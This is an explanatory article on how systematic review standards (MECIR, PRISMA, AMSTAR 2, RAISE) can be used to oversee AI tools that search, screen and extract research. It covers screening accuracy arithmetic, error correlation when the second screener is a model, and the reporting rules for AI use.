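# Systematic review standards as oversight criteria for AI that searches, screens and summarises research

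## What is a systematic review, and which of its steps can AI do?

A systematic review is a study that finds, selects, appraises and combines all the research on a question using methods fixed in advance. It is the strictest form of evidence synthesis, a term that covers every method of combining research findings. *Faster yet Reliable Systematic Reviews with AI* (Tahmasebi, Eisele-Metzger and Gartlehner, 2026) points out that most clinical guidelines, such as those for blood pressure targets or vaccination schedules, trace back to a systematic review. Environmental and social policy also draw on these reviews. The best-known producer is Cochrane, an international network that reviews health research; the Campbell Collaboration does similar work on social programmes.

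Systematic reviews take a long time. *Analysis of the time and workers needed to conduct systematic reviews* (2017) covered 195 medical reviews and found a mean of 67.3 weeks from registration to publication, with about five authors on each. Its data stop in 2014, but nothing suggests that reviews have become faster since. *Assessment of publication time in Campbell Systematic Reviews* (Pan, Ge and colleagues, 2024) gives the median time from published plan to published review as 21 months in one place and 2.4 years in another. Both are close to the two-year median it cites for Cochrane reviews. Teams also underestimate how long a review will take. *How long does it take to complete and publish a systematic review* found that teams reviewing animal research planned on a median of 6.8 months, but needed 11.5 to submit and 16.2 to publish. New studies keep appearing during that time, so a review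 can be out of date on the day it is published.

AI systems can now do some of the work of a systematic review in hours, and The New Republic's *How AI Is Reshaping Science’s Most Trusted Tool* describes products that attempt all of it in response to a typed question. People trust systematic reviews because strict rules govern how reviewers do each step and what they disclose about it. Review organisations wrote those rules for human reviewers. Whether the rules can also be used to oversee AI depends on what the steps are and what the AI does at each one.

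### One review from start to finish

Suppose a team wants to know whether supervised exercise classes prevent falls among people over 65 who live at home. The team first specifies the population, intervention, comparison and outcome it will study, a scheme reviewers call PICO. It then writes a protocol that lists the inclusion criteria, the databases to search, the data to collect and the analyses to run. The team registers the protocol publicly before the search begins, because a team that sets its criteria after seeing the results can unintentionally choose criteria that exclude studies with unwelcome findings.

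The team turns its question into long chains of terms joined by AND, OR and NOT, and runs them in several databases and in trial registers, which list studies that never reached a journal. Because databases overlap, software removes duplicates by matching titles, authors and dates. That leaves 10,000 records, each a database entry with a title, an abstract and a citation. One trial may produce several records, such as a conference abstract, a main article and a follow-up. Li, Higgins and Deeks (2024), in Chapter 5 of the Cochrane Handbook, tell reviewers to link these so that the trial counts once. To keep the arithmetic simple, each relevant study in this example has a single record.

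The next step is screening, in which reviewers select the studies that meet the criteria. Two reviewers independently go through all 10,000 titles and abstracts and keep the 500 that might qualify. They read those 500 articles in full and include 40 studies. They also check the reference lists of the 40 for anything the search missed, but in this case they find nothing new.

The falls review is ordinary in size. Scotti, Young and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Automation in Evidence Synthesis*, examined 2,271 reviews from Cochrane, Campbell and the journal *Environmental Evidence*. The average number of records per review rose from 3,514 in 2017 to 9,377 in 2024, though the spread is so wide that a few very large searches must account for much of that average. At the 30 seconds per record that Scotti and colleagues assume, screening titles and abstracts for the average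 review in 2024 took each screener about 78 hours. The falls review takes each of its two screeners 83 hours.

The next step is data extraction, in which the team copies the methods, participants and results of each of the 40 studies into a structured table. The checklist in the Handbook chapter includes the dates of enrolment, the source of funding, and how many people withdrew from each group and why. Two reviewers also judge each study's risk of bias, which is how far its design or conduct may have distorted its result. For a randomised trial they look at five things: how the trial assigned people to groups, whether participants departed from the assigned treatment, what outcome data are missing, how the trial measured the outcome, and whether its authors picked which result to report.

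If the studies are similar enough, the team combines their results in a meta-analysis, which is a weighted average. Study *i* has a result yᵢ with a standard error SEᵢ (its statistical uncertainty); its weight is wᵢ = 1/SEᵢ², and the combined estimate is Σwᵢyᵢ / Σwᵢ. Large trials with precise results therefore count for more. A common variant adds the variance between studies to each SEᵢ², which makes the weights more equal. The team then grades the certainty of the evidence, usually with a method called GRADE, on four levels from high to very low. It lowers the grade if, for instance, the trials are badly run or contradict one another. Finally, the team writes up the review, reporting the number of articles at each stage and its reasons for excluding any it had read in full.

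### Measuring a screener

Suppose a machine does the first pass through the 10,000 records, and we compare its decisions with the team's. The team's 40 inclusions are the reference standard, meaning they count as correct. The machine keeps 38 of the 40 relevant records and rejects 95% of the other 9,960.

| | Relevant | Irrelevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine keeps | 38 | 498 | 536 |
| Machine rejects | 2 | 9,462 | 9,464 |
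| Total | 40 | 9,960 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity, which computer scientists call recall, is the share of relevant items that a process finds, here 38 out of 40, or 95%. Specificity is the share of irrelevant items that it rejects, here 9,462 out of 9,960, also 95%. Precision is the share of selected items that are relevant, here 38 out of 536, or only 7%.

The two figures of 95% apply to groups of very different sizes. The machine misses 5% of the 40 relevant studies, which is two, and passes on 5% of the 9,960 irrelevant records, which is about 500, so thirteen in every fourteen records it passes on are irrelevant. The two reviewers in this example did about as well, passing on 460 irrelevant records along with the 40 relevant ones, a specificity of 95.4%. Precision is low mostly because relevant records are rare. In the 2017 analysis of medical reviews, the average share of records that ended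 up in the review was 2.94%, against 0.4% here, and at that rate the same machine would have a precision of about 37%. This rarity also makes the percentage of correct decisions useless as a measure, since a program that rejected all 10,000 records would be right 99.6% of the time.

If an irrelevant record gets through screening, reviewers spend some time reading it and then remove it at the full-text stage. Nobody notices a missed study, and unless it turns up in another article's reference list, it is permanently left out of the statistics and the published result. If the two missing trials resemble the other 38, the estimate becomes slightly less certain, but if they have something in common, such as vague abstracts or a finding of no benefit, the estimate itself shifts.

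Cochrane's current trial of AI tools reflects this asymmetry. Gartlehner, in *Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods*, says a tool must leave the trial if its screening sensitivity is below 80%, or if the upper end of the confidence interval is below 95%. A tool with 80% sensitivity would miss eight studies in the falls review. The corresponding thresholds for specificity are 50% and 60%, and they apply only to full texts, not to titles and abstracts. All these thresholds come from a survey of what users expect rather than a calculation of harm.

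All of this assumes that the reference standard is correct. A relevant study that both reviewers overlooked is counted among the 9,960 "irrelevant" records, so a machine that found it would be marked wrong.

### Four kinds of automation

Software that follows fixed rules has long helped reviewers run searches and remove duplicates. Newer tools learn from data, and they differ in what they need from the reviewer and what they leave unread.

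A trained classifier learns from records that people have already labelled. Cochrane's best-known classifier learned from a large collection of labelled abstracts to separate randomised trials from everything else by the words they contain. It scores each new record; records below a threshold are discarded unread, and the rest go to people. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity but also lets through more records that aren't randomised trials. Cochrane's *Data and tools* puts the classifier's sensitivity at 99%. It also describes the workflow around it, Screen4Me, which first reuses earlier verdicts on the same records, then applies the classifier, then sends what remains to an online crowd of screeners. The classifier doesn't assess whether a trial is about a particular topic, such as falls, so it can serve hundreds of reviews.

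Ranking tools learn during the review, through a technique called active learning. The reviewer screens a first batch of records, and the model is trained on those decisions, moves the remaining records most likely to be relevant to the top, and retrains as more decisions come in. An unrepresentative first batch can skew the ranking. Ranking changes only the order of the work, so a team that still screens all 10,000 records has delegated no decision. The team saves work by stopping early. For example, if reviewers have screened 4,000 records and the last 300 were all irrelevant, they may stop and treat the other 6,000 as rejected. Some teams stop after a run of irrelevant records like this one, others at a fixed probability score, and others when a statistical test indicates that they have probably found 95% of the relevant records. Stopping after a run of irrelevant records is risky if a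 cluster of relevant records further down the list uses unfamiliar vocabulary.

Review teams often don't report their stopping criterion. Scotti and colleagues found 96 reviews in which software had excluded records that no person had read, and 57 of these did not specify the criterion. Nine others used fixed probability cut-offs, ranging from below 0.1% to below 70%, and none of the nine justified its cut-off with data.

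A large language model, an AI system trained on text that answers written instructions, needs no labelled batch. The reviewer writes the inclusion criteria into the instructions, supplies one title and abstract at a time, and gets back a decision, usually with a reason. For data extraction, the reviewer instead supplies a full article and a list of the items wanted. *Every record or rank and stop* (2026), a conference abstract, presents screening with a language model as a way to avoid the unread tail that ranking leaves behind, since the model can process every record. But no person has looked at the 9,464 records the model rejected, which include the two lost studies. In extraction, the typical errors are omitted outcomes and, worse, invented numbers, which *A Practical Guide to Evidence Synthesis* warns can pass unnoticed into the meta-analysis.

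An agent chains the steps together. Given a question, it writes and runs searches, screens the results, extracts data and drafts a summary, with a language model choosing each next action. Losses accumulate across the steps. If the search finds 95% of the relevant studies, and the first screen and the full-text stage each keep 95% of those that reach them, about 34 of 40 relevant studies remain, even though each stage loses only 5%. An agent can also search only the sources it has access to, and many of the best databases are behind a paywall.

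### What reviewers use in 2026

Reviewers routinely use classifiers and ranking. They also use language models widely, but mostly for peripheral tasks, and they still rarely use agents in formal reviews.

Estimates of how many reviewers use automation depend on what is counted. In a 2022 survey cited by Tahmasebi and colleagues, 89% of 253 people who produce reviews, health technology assessments or guidelines had used an automation tool at some time, which could include software without machine learning. Scotti and colleagues examined published reviews and found that 13% of those from 2023 and 12% of those from 2024 reported using machine learning, nearly always for screening. In a further 37% of the 2024 reviews, the team named a tool with optional machine learning but did not say whether they had used that feature. Covidence, the most popular screening program, has ranked records by default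 since 2022, so some of those teams probably used machine learning without reporting it.

Authors who declare using AI mostly report using it to help with writing. *Bibliometric, methodological and reporting characteristics of systematic reviews* (Bastounis, Lagojda and colleagues, 2026) examined 188 reviews that carried a formal AI statement, and 92% of them declared using the tools only for writing. The search dates from May 2025 and 70% of the reviews came from journals linked to Elsevier, so the figure describes declared use in only part of the literature.

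The main review organisations want evidence before they allow language models to do the core steps. Their joint guidance is RAISE (Responsible use of AI in evidence SynthEsis). Thomas and Hair, in *Introducing Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis (RAISE)*, explain that a team using AI to screen, extract data or appraise quality must first show that it performs well enough in that particular review. In the RAISE table that Cochrane reproduces, search agents are acceptable for getting an early sense of a literature but not for formal retrieval. Cochrane's own trial compares two products, Laser AI and Nested Knowledge, with ordinary human work inside reviews in progress. In September, Cochrane (2026) still expected the findings later that year.

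### Oversight by someone other than the maker

Oversight of such a system means that someone other than the tool's maker can tell whether its output deserves trust. Readers can't tell from the finished summary on exercise and falls that two trials are missing. An outsider needs access to the decisions behind the summary, and test results that the maker could not have skewed. Such results are scarce, and *Large language models for systematic reviews* (2026) found that almost none of the evaluations it examined described safeguards to keep test data from influencing how the model was set up.

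Independence can be a matter of degree. Gartlehner, who presents the Cochrane trial, discloses that one of his institutions, RTI International, invested in Nested Knowledge in 2024, though he has no personal stake in the company. Asking a person to check the output is not enough either, because they may not do it. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) surveyed 63 students, researchers and professionals about a review system with compulsory checkpoints, and a substantial share said they would accept its AI-written synthesis without verifying it. These are survey answers, and people may well check less under deadline pressure.

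## What do review standards demand, and which demands can be applied to a machine?

Readers of a review can't see what the reviewers missed, even when people did all the work. Review organisations responded by writing down how a careful team works, so that editors, funders and readers could check a review against the list. Conduct standards govern how a team does the review, for example by requiring two people to judge each study. Reporting standards govern what the published article discloses, such as how many people judged each study. *Reporting the review*, a chapter of the Cochrane Handbook (Cumpston, Lasserson and colleagues, 2026), separates the two because good reporting can't improve poor conduct, while poor reporting can hide whether the conduct was good or bad.

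### The main standards and who enforces them

In 2008 the US Congress ordered the Institute of Medicine, which advised the nation on health, to write standards for systematic reviews. The resulting report, *Finding What Works in Health Care* (2011), contains 21 standards, divided into 82 "elements of performance" that run from choosing the team to publishing the review. The committee wrote them for publicly funded reviews that compare medical treatments, and hoped that the federal agencies paying for such reviews would adopt them. The Institute could not enforce them itself. The committee called the evidence for many steps sparse and every standard provisional, and admitted that few if any of its members had ever worked on a review that met them all. A successor is under discussion. At the National Academies in February, Moher (2026) urged in *Assessing Quality, Transparency, and Reporting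 of Individual Studies* that any new guidance include standards for AI.

Cochrane's conduct standards have more force. *Methodological Expectations of Cochrane Intervention Reviews (MECIR)* (Higgins, Lasserson and colleagues, 2023) numbers them C1 to C75 and labels each one "mandatory" or "highly desirable". A review team must justify any departure from a mandatory item but may skip a highly desirable one without explanation. Cochrane has built the items into its editors' checklists and the software its authors write in. But the standards bind only Cochrane reviews, and most systematic reviews are published elsewhere.

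PRISMA 2020 is the reporting standard that most authors encounter. *The PRISMA 2020 statement* (Page, McKenzie and colleagues, 2021) lists 27 items that a review article should contain, and many journals ask for the completed checklist with the manuscript. Almost 200 journals and review organisations endorsed the previous version. Under PRISMA-S, an extension that covers literature searches in more detail, authors should reproduce each search strategy exactly as they ran it.

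Other instruments are for people deciding whether to rely on a finished review, chiefly guideline developers and people who write reviews of reviews. *AMSTAR 2* (Shea, Reeves and colleagues, 2017) has 16 questions, seven of them critical. *The Effectiveness of Preventative Interventions to Reduce Mental Health Problems*, a review of reviews, sets out the scoring. A review with no critical weakness is rated "high" confidence if it has at most one minor weakness and "moderate" if it has several. One critical weakness makes it "low", and two or more make it "critically low". With *ROBIS* (Whiting and colleagues, 2016), the appraiser answers guiding questions about four areas (the eligibility criteria, the finding and selection of studies, data collection and appraisal, and the synthesis) and then judges the review's overall risk of bias instead of tallying weaknesses.

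GRADE rates the evidence, not the review, so a flawless review of bad trials should end with a low grade. Cochrane requires reviewers to plan the GRADE assessment in the protocol and to consider five things for each outcome: risk of bias, inconsistency between studies, imprecision, indirectness (studies of somewhat different people or treatments) and publication bias.

### What the demands have in common

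Nearly every requirement in these documents is for a record, a procedure, a result or a reasoned judgement, and these four kinds differ in how well they apply when an AI system does the work.

| Demand | Actual items | With an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Records | MECIR C36: document every search in enough detail to reproduce it. PRISMA 16b: cite studies that looked eligible but did not qualify, and explain why. Institute of Medicine 2.8: publish the protocol and its amendments. | Carries over. Software can keep fuller records than people do. |
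| Procedures | MECIR C39: at least two people decide independently whether a study is eligible. MECIR C46: at least two people independently extract outcome data. | The wording presumes people. Two machine runs can imitate the procedure without its benefit. |
| Results | MECIR C51: compare the effects shown in the review with those in the original reports. Institute of Medicine 3.3.4: test and retest screeners. | Carries over, but neither item sets a pass mark. |
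| Judgements | MECIR C54: justify each risk-of-bias rating. MECIR C62: combine studies only if they are similar enough for a clinically meaningful answer. | A system can supply reasons. Someone still has to decide whether they are good ones. |

### Records

A search agent can satisfy the demand for search records easily if it works with ordinary database queries, since it can log each query with its date and the number of hits. It's harder when the system searches by meaning and not by matching words. Elicit, a company that sells an AI review product, concedes that this kind of search is less transparent and less reproducible than keyword searching, and now offers both. (Published keyword searches are not always repeatable either, as a later section shows.)

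Under MECIR C41, a team must give a reason for excluding any study that a reader might reasonably expect to find in the review. For records rejected on title and abstract, the stage where machines are used most, the team need only give a count. In the falls review from the previous section, the published report would therefore give only a total for the 9,464 records that the machine rejected, which included two relevant trials. The Institute of Medicine's element 3.4.2 is stricter. Under it, a team should document what happened to each report, with reasons "if appropriate".

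Cochrane's leniency is sensible for people. Even at 30 seconds each, typing a reason for each of those 9,464 rejections would take 79 hours, nearly all of it spent on articles about other topics. A language model can write a reason for every record at little extra cost. An overseer can therefore ask for a complete list of a machine's decisions, with reasons, which would be unreasonable to ask of two human reviewers.

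Standards for human work also call for a record of who did it. Li and colleagues recommend that the data form record the extractor's name, the date, and the report each item came from. For a language model, the natural equivalent is to record the product, the exact version, the date and the full instructions. PRISMA already covers part of this. According to the EQUATOR Network's *8. Selection Process*, a guide to the PRISMA item on selecting studies, authors who use a classifier should identify the version and report any threshold they applied. If the classifier removed records before screening, the flow diagram should show how many.

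The protocol needs more thought because a language model's instructions are themselves criteria. Teams usually have to revise them after a test run because the first version leads the model to misread something, and doing so on a small pilot set is legitimate. But if a team keeps rewording the instructions while watching which trials are included or excluded, it is doing what the protocol exists to prevent, even if the published criteria never change. The Institute of Medicine's rule that teams publish amendments would catch this if teams treated the instructions as part of the protocol.

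### Why two people screen

Double screening is the best-known procedure in systematic reviewing. According to Higgins and colleagues, a second screener reduces mistakes and the chance that one person's biases decide which studies are included.

The rule that two people must select studies is less strict than its reputation suggests. Two people must make the final decision on eligibility, usually from the full text. For the first pass through titles and abstracts, which removes most records, Cochrane's *Selecting studies to include in the review* calls a second person "desirable, but not mandatory". The Institute of Medicine asks for two people at both stages. Under AMSTAR 2, leaving selection to one person is a minor weakness, so a review with no other fault can still earn the top rating. A missing list of excluded studies lowers the rating far more. *Telenursing as an Effective Ally for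 Improving Patient Outcomes in Diabetes?*, another review of reviews, rated two reviews "low" when that list was the only critical item they had failed.

The strongest evidence for using two screeners comes from a randomised trial reported in *Single-reviewer abstract screening missed 13 percent of relevant studies* (2020). Gartlehner, Affengruber and colleagues ran the trial on Cochrane Crowd, an online platform where volunteers screen records. They randomly assigned 280 participants to 100 abstracts each, on either a drug topic or a public health topic. After a training exercise, the participants applied fixed criteria and made 24,942 decisions on 2,000 abstracts, about 12 per abstract. With two published reviews as the reference standard, sensitivity was 86.6% (95% confidence interval 80.6% to 91.2%) for single screeners and 97.5% (95.1% to 98.8%) for pairs.

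In a review with 40 relevant studies, a single screener would miss about five and a pair would miss about one. Specificity fell from 79.2% for single screeners to 68.7% for pairs, as expected if a record is kept whenever either screener keeps it. With 9,960 irrelevant records, pairs like these would send roughly 1,050 more articles to the full-text stage than a single screener would. A second screener also adds time at the first stage. *Characteristics and recovery methods of studies falsely excluded during literature screening* estimates that using only one saves about 60% of screening time.

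Experienced reviewers may do better alone than the crowd did. Waffenschmidt, Knelangen and colleagues (2019), in *Single screening versus conventional double screening for study selection in systematic reviews*, excluded evaluations that used students or novices, which left 23 single screenings. The median share of missed studies was 5%, with a range of 0 to 58%. It is less clear whether the misses matter. *Increasing the efficiency of study selection for systematic reviews using prioritization tools* cites one analysis in which single screening substantially changed the conclusions in three of six cases, and another in which it changed none.

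More people do not guarantee a good result either. Cochrane Crowd screened 10,198 records for *Cognitive bias modification for social anxiety*, a recent living review (one that its authors keep updating), and found 109 of the 123 eligible studies, a sensitivity of 89%. The review team had screened the same records, so the review did not lose the 14 studies the crowd missed. The team attributed the misses to complicated eligibility criteria and a training module with only five practice records.

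### The arithmetic of a second screener

Two screeners lose a study only when both of them miss it. Let p₁ and p₂ be their individual chances of missing a relevant study, and let r be the correlation between their misses. Then

P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1−p₁)p₂(1−p₂))

The product p₁p₂ is the chance that both screeners miss a study if their errors are independent. The rest of the formula is how much that chance rises because they tend to miss the same studies.

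If two screeners each miss 13% of relevant studies and their misses are independent, both miss 0.13 × 0.13, or 1.7%. If their misses are correlated at r = 0.5, both miss about 7%. At r = 1, both miss 13%, and the second screener catches nothing the first missed. In a review with 40 relevant studies, the pair would miss an average of 0.7, 2.9 and 5.2 studies respectively.

Screeners' errors can be correlated even if they never confer, because some abstracts are harder to judge than others. Suppose 90% of relevant abstracts are so clear that every screener keeps them, and the other 10% are so vague that every screener rejects them. Each screener then misses 10% of the relevant studies, and any pair of screeners misses the same 10%. More generally, let q be the chance that a randomly chosen screener misses a given relevant study. For two screeners drawn from the same pool, with an average miss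 rate p, the correlation between their errors is the variance of q across studies divided by p(1−p). It is 0 when all studies are equally hard, and 1 when every study is either certain to be kept or certain to be missed.

The crowd trial allows a rough estimate of r for people. Single screeners missed 13.4% of relevant studies, so pairs making independent errors would have missed 1.8%. Actual pairs missed 2.5%, which implies a correlation of about 0.06. Taking the single-screener rate as given, the confidence interval for the pairs allows values from slightly below zero to about 0.27. For irrelevant records, the same calculation gives about 0.36. Screeners wrongly included the same irrelevant abstracts fairly often, but their misses of relevant ones were close to independent, which is why a second person helped so much.

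### When the second screener is a model

Under PRISMA, a review should report whether its reviewers worked independently, which the EQUATOR Network defines as being unaware of each other's decisions. Two runs of one language model in separate sessions meet that definition. But they have the same training and instructions, so they may make the same mistakes. Two people working separately usually make different mistakes, because their training differs and they get tired at different times.

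A model with its randomness turned down gives nearly the same answer each time, so r is close to 1. With the randomness turned up, a second run will include some borderline abstracts that the first rejected, but it won't correct a consistent misreading. If the model takes "living at home" to exclude sheltered housing, it will reject the sheltered-housing trials on every run. Cochrane's two reasons for double screening are to catch mistakes and to reduce a single reviewer's bias. A second run may catch a few mistakes, but it doesn't reduce the bias.

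Screening with two different models is better than screening twice with one, though perhaps not by much. Developers train their models on much of the same text, and a team normally gives both models the same criteria, so an ambiguous criterion can mislead both. Wang, Qasem and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Emergency Department Overcrowding*, used two models from Meta's LLaMA family as the two screeners. Different people entered each model's decisions into the screening software, and another person settled conflicts. People also looked at records for which a model's stated confidence was below 80%. A record that both models rejected with stated confidence of 80% or more could therefore be excluded without any person having judged it.

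The team tested the models on 150 records that people had labelled, 80 of them relevant. One model missed 26 of the 80 and the other missed 16, which gives sensitivities of 67.5% and 80%. The pair would lose only the records that both models missed, and these totals don't determine how many that is. If the errors were independent, both models would miss about five of the 80, and at a correlation of 0.5 they would both miss about 13. At worst they would both miss 16, and the pair would be no better than the stronger model alone. To judge whether the two models work as "independent reviewers", an overseer needs the number of relevant records that both missed, which a team can count from a test set like this one without extra labelling.

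This review also shows how reviewers can use an AI system at a stage where Cochrane does not insist on two people. The models rejected 1,498 of the 1,888 records at the first screen. People in pairs then read the full texts of everything that passed, as Cochrane requires.

Pairing a person with a model is more promising, because their mistakes should overlap less. Suppose the person misses 13% of relevant records and the model misses 5%. If their errors were independent, both would miss the same record only 0.65% of the time. Even with a correlation of 0.3, the joint miss rate would stay below 3%, which is better than either alone. But the person still has to read all 10,000 records, so the team saves only one screener's time.

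Vendors have an obvious interest in going further. Elicit offers its model as a second reviewer, but also advertises that the model alone approaches the accuracy of two people, with 97% sensitivity on abstracts against 98% for human pairs. The human figures it quotes match those of the crowd trial after rounding. If they come from that trial, Elicit is comparing volunteers who screened two particular topics with a model that screened other records. A fair comparison would give both the same abstracts. The company also wrongly writes that PRISMA expects "dual review for every paper". Under PRISMA, authors should report how many reviewers screened each record and whether they worked independently, so a team that used one screener complies by saying so.

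### Accuracy

None of these standards sets a minimum sensitivity for screening. MECIR C32 calls for searches that maximise sensitivity while keeping precision reasonable, but gives no number. The Institute of Medicine's element 3.3.4 comes closer because it calls for teams to test and retest their screeners, but it sets no passing score. Under PRISMA, authors who trained a classifier during the review should report how they checked for missed studies, but a team could report that its check went badly and still meet the item.

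MECIR C51 requires authors to compare the size and direction of each effect in the review with the original report, which catches typing errors and reversed signs. This check works just as well on numbers that a language model extracted, and arguably matters more there because the model may invent numbers. But it covers only the studies in the review, so it can't reveal a missing one.

The standards concentrate on procedure because nobody knows the complete set of relevant studies for a new review, so nobody can calculate how many the team missed. Finding out would require a second team to repeat the work, and even then both teams might overlook the same trial. Double screening is a substitute for this measurement. It lets the team show that it took a precaution that usually helps, even though it can't show that it found every study.

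A machine's performance is much easier to measure than a human team's. A developer can run a model on the records of a hundred finished reviews, compare its decisions with the published ones, and repeat the test when the model changes. Nobody could test a human team this way. A minimum sensitivity is therefore a practical requirement for software, though it would not have been for people. The thresholds in Cochrane's current trial are an early example.

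However, a model's score on past reviews may not hold for a new question, and checking the model within a single review is difficult because relevant records are rare. Even with 80 relevant records in their test set, Wang and colleagues got a 95% confidence interval of 70% to 87% for the better model's sensitivity. In the falls review, only 0.4% of records are relevant, so a random sample containing 80 relevant ones would need 20,000 records, twice as many as the search returned.

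### Judgements with stated reasons

Some standards require reviewers to give a judgement and the reasoning behind it. Under MECIR C54 and C55, reviewers must justify each risk-of-bias rating and record its source, such as a quotation from the trial report. The Institute of Medicine's standards include explaining in plain terms how a study's flaws could bias its results.

A language model can fill in all of these boxes. For a trial in the falls review, it quotes the report's statement that staff assigned participants "using sealed envelopes" and rates the assignment as low risk. Anyone can confirm in seconds that the phrase is in the article, but the phrase may not justify the rating. An experienced reviewer would want to know whether the envelopes were opaque and numbered, because staff can see through thin ones or open them out of order. Because the model must show its source, someone who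 knows this can easily spot the mistake. A later section covers how closely AI ratings agree with human ones.

A model's stated reason for a decision is also generated text, and it may not describe what produced the decision. The same applies to its stated confidence. Wang and colleagues explain that their confidence scores were percentages the model was instructed to put at the end of its answer, not the result of a statistical calculation. An 80% cut-off on these scores helped determine which records a person would look at. Before relying on such a score, a team would need to show that the model makes fewer mistakes when it reports higher confidence.

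A few demands can apply only to people. The Institute of Medicine wants team members to disclose conflicts of interest and anyone with a clear financial conflict to be excluded from the team. A model has no financial interests, but the company that built it may profit from a favourable review of its own product or its customers' products, so both the company and the team that chose the tool have to disclose their conflicts. Reviewers also remain responsible for the finished review, including the decision to use AI, according to *Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis across Cochrane* (Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues, 2025), written on behalf of four review organisations that support the aims of RAISE.

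### A fully reported review can still be wrong

The main objection to using these standards for oversight is that a review can satisfy a reporting checklist and still reach the wrong answer. Page and colleagues warn against using PRISMA to assess how well a team conducted its review. If a review of fall-prevention trials used one language model to screen, missed two trials that found no benefit, and described the process accurately, it would still meet all of PRISMA's requirements. Appraisers using AMSTAR 2 or ROBIS examine methods more critically, but they still work mostly from what the article discloses, and the article can't list trials that the review team never noticed.

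AI makes the objection stronger. Until recently, complete reporting was at least a weak sign of care, because it took effort and many teams left things out. Cumpston and colleagues describe a survey of 300 reviews from 2020 in which at least a fifth did not report basics such as the years searched or the methods of data collection, and fewer than half mentioned a protocol or registration. Software can now produce the flow diagram, the search log and the table of study characteristics automatically, so a complete report is no longer evidence that anyone was careful.

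Disclosure lets other people find out where a review went wrong, though it doesn't make the review right. *PRISMA 2020 explanation and elaboration* states that the aim is to give enough detail for users to judge whether the findings are trustworthy and for others to replicate the work.

In their emergency department review, Wang and colleagues describe their 150 test records as a random sample of the 1,888 they had to screen. People judged about 53% of the sample relevant, so the whole set should contain about 1,000 relevant records, but only 390 passed the screen. The sample may not have been representative, the people who labelled it may have read the criteria more generously than the person who settled the conflicts, or the screen may have rejected several hundred records that it should have kept. Readers can notice the discrepancy only because the team published all three numbers. To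 find out which explanation is correct, readers would need the decisions on the 1,498 rejected records, but PRISMA calls only for a count of those.

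## What rules have review organisations written for AI?

The standards in the previous section do not specify how much evidence a team needs before it lets a language model reject records. In late 2025, Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, JBI (a health research organisation at the University of Adelaide) and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence published a joint position statement that covers every kind of automation, from fixed-rule software to language models. It refers authors to RAISE for detail.

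### What authors must produce

The statement by Flemyng and colleagues lets review authors use AI on four conditions: they remain responsible for the review, the AI does not compromise the review's rigour, they report what the AI did, and a human oversees the AI.

Authors are responsible for their review, so they can't blame the software for a missed trial. They have to read evaluations of the tool critically and explain why it suits their review.

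Review authors need evidence that an AI tool won't compromise rigour. They can cite published evaluations, point to a similar review that justified using the same tool, or pilot it in their own review. Flemyng and colleagues advise authors to be more confident in a tool when its test data resemble their review, and to consider who will use the review and how much error those users could tolerate.

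The reporting condition is the most detailed. Authors must declare any AI that makes or suggests a judgement, whether about a study's eligibility, risk of bias or data, the certainty of the evidence, or the wording of a summary. They generally don't have to declare help with spelling and grammar. For each tool, they must give the name, version, date, purpose, justification and limitations, as well as the tool's sources of funding and their own interests in it. They should also publish the instructions, outputs, data and code "wherever possible and practical". For the emergency department review, that would include the decisions on the rejected records, but a reluctant team could easily avoid publishing them by saying it was impractical.

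Human oversight is the vaguest of the four conditions. Flemyng explains in *Right tool, right job*, a guide for Cochrane authors, that a team meets it by meeting the other three, because oversight is essentially a conscious and justified decision to use AI. On that reading, a person can oversee a screening tool without looking at most of its decisions. Flemyng and Lenkewitz give an example in their training slides, *Exploring responsible AI use in evidence synthesis*, where a team under time pressure is reviewing public health measures against the effects of climate change for national policymakers. If the tool performs well enough, it may screen titles and abstracts on its own, provided that it flags disagreements and people can audit every decision.

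### RAISE and its division of duties

RAISE began with members of Cochrane, Campbell and an international group working on review automation. According to Thomas and Hair, more than 30 other authors then joined. The team ran an online survey that drew 164 responses, posted one paper in September 2024 and expanded it into three in summer 2025. One recommends practices for each role, another covers how to build and evaluate tools, and the third covers how to choose and use them. Version 4, which Cochrane dates to early March 2026, has updated tables of what AI can do at each step, a short classification of the ways to use it, and clearer instructions for assessing a tool.

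| Role | Main duties under RAISE |
|---|---|
| Reviewer | Stay responsible for the review, report AI use, comply with legal and ethical rules |
| Methodologist | Evaluate tools impartially and openly, develop best practice together with developers |
| Review organisation | Write AI rules into its policies, support authors, monitor AI use in its own work |
| Tool developer | Build and test openly, disclose limitations and interests, keep monitoring the tool |

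Reviewers who use an AI tool are responsible for the result, but they can't judge whether the tool suits their review unless its developer has published what it was tested on. Flemyng and colleagues therefore call on developers to publish how their tools work, along with full evaluations and known weaknesses and biases, but they can't compel developers to do so.

Under the guidance on evaluation, developers should write a language model's instructions using one set of records and test them on another, since instructions tuned to a set of records will perform better on that set than on others. They should also check whether the model gives consistent answers when they repeat a request. Where a product combines several tools, evaluators should test each one separately. This matters for agents because a good final summary can hide a poor search.

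### Assessing a tool before using it

The core of RAISE for reviewers is the "responsible handover framework", a set of questions about a tool, grouped under five headings. Suppose the team reviewing exercise and falls is considering a commercial product that uses a language model to screen titles and abstracts.

To assess the product's purpose, the team asks whether the developer has defined the intended use, whether that use matches the team's task, and whether the planned human oversight is adequate. For a language model, the team also asks whether the product records the model version and the instructions. This product does well on these questions because its documentation describes first-pass screening for health reviews, and it saves the version and instructions with every decision.

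The team asks where the training and test data came from, whether they resemble its own subject, and what languages, regions or dates they leave out. The vendor tested the product on 20 published reviews, 18 of them about drugs and none about exercise. It licenses the underlying model from another company and doesn't know what text that company trained it on. Flemyng and Lenkewitz treat this lack of information as normal for tools built on language models.

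The team also needs to know whether the test data were separate from the training data. Flemyng and Lenkewitz compare two medical students, one who scored 95% after seeing a leaked exam paper and one who scored 68% without seeing it. A published review lists the studies it included, so the model's training data may contain the answers to a test based on that review. Reviews published after the model's training ended would make a fairer test.

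The team asks whether anyone has published a validation in enough detail to replicate, whether its measures are appropriate, whether the result meets the team's own threshold, and whether performance could change over time. The vendor reports an average sensitivity of 96% across the 20 reviews, with a range of 84% to 100%. A university group with no ties to the vendor found 93% on six other reviews. If the tool's sensitivity on the falls review were 84%, it would miss about six of the 40 relevant studies. The vendor has replaced the underlying model since both tests, so neither figure strictly applies to the current product.

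To assess usability, the team considers its own skills, the cost, and the training and support available. Its librarian has written screening instructions before, and the vendor runs a help desk.

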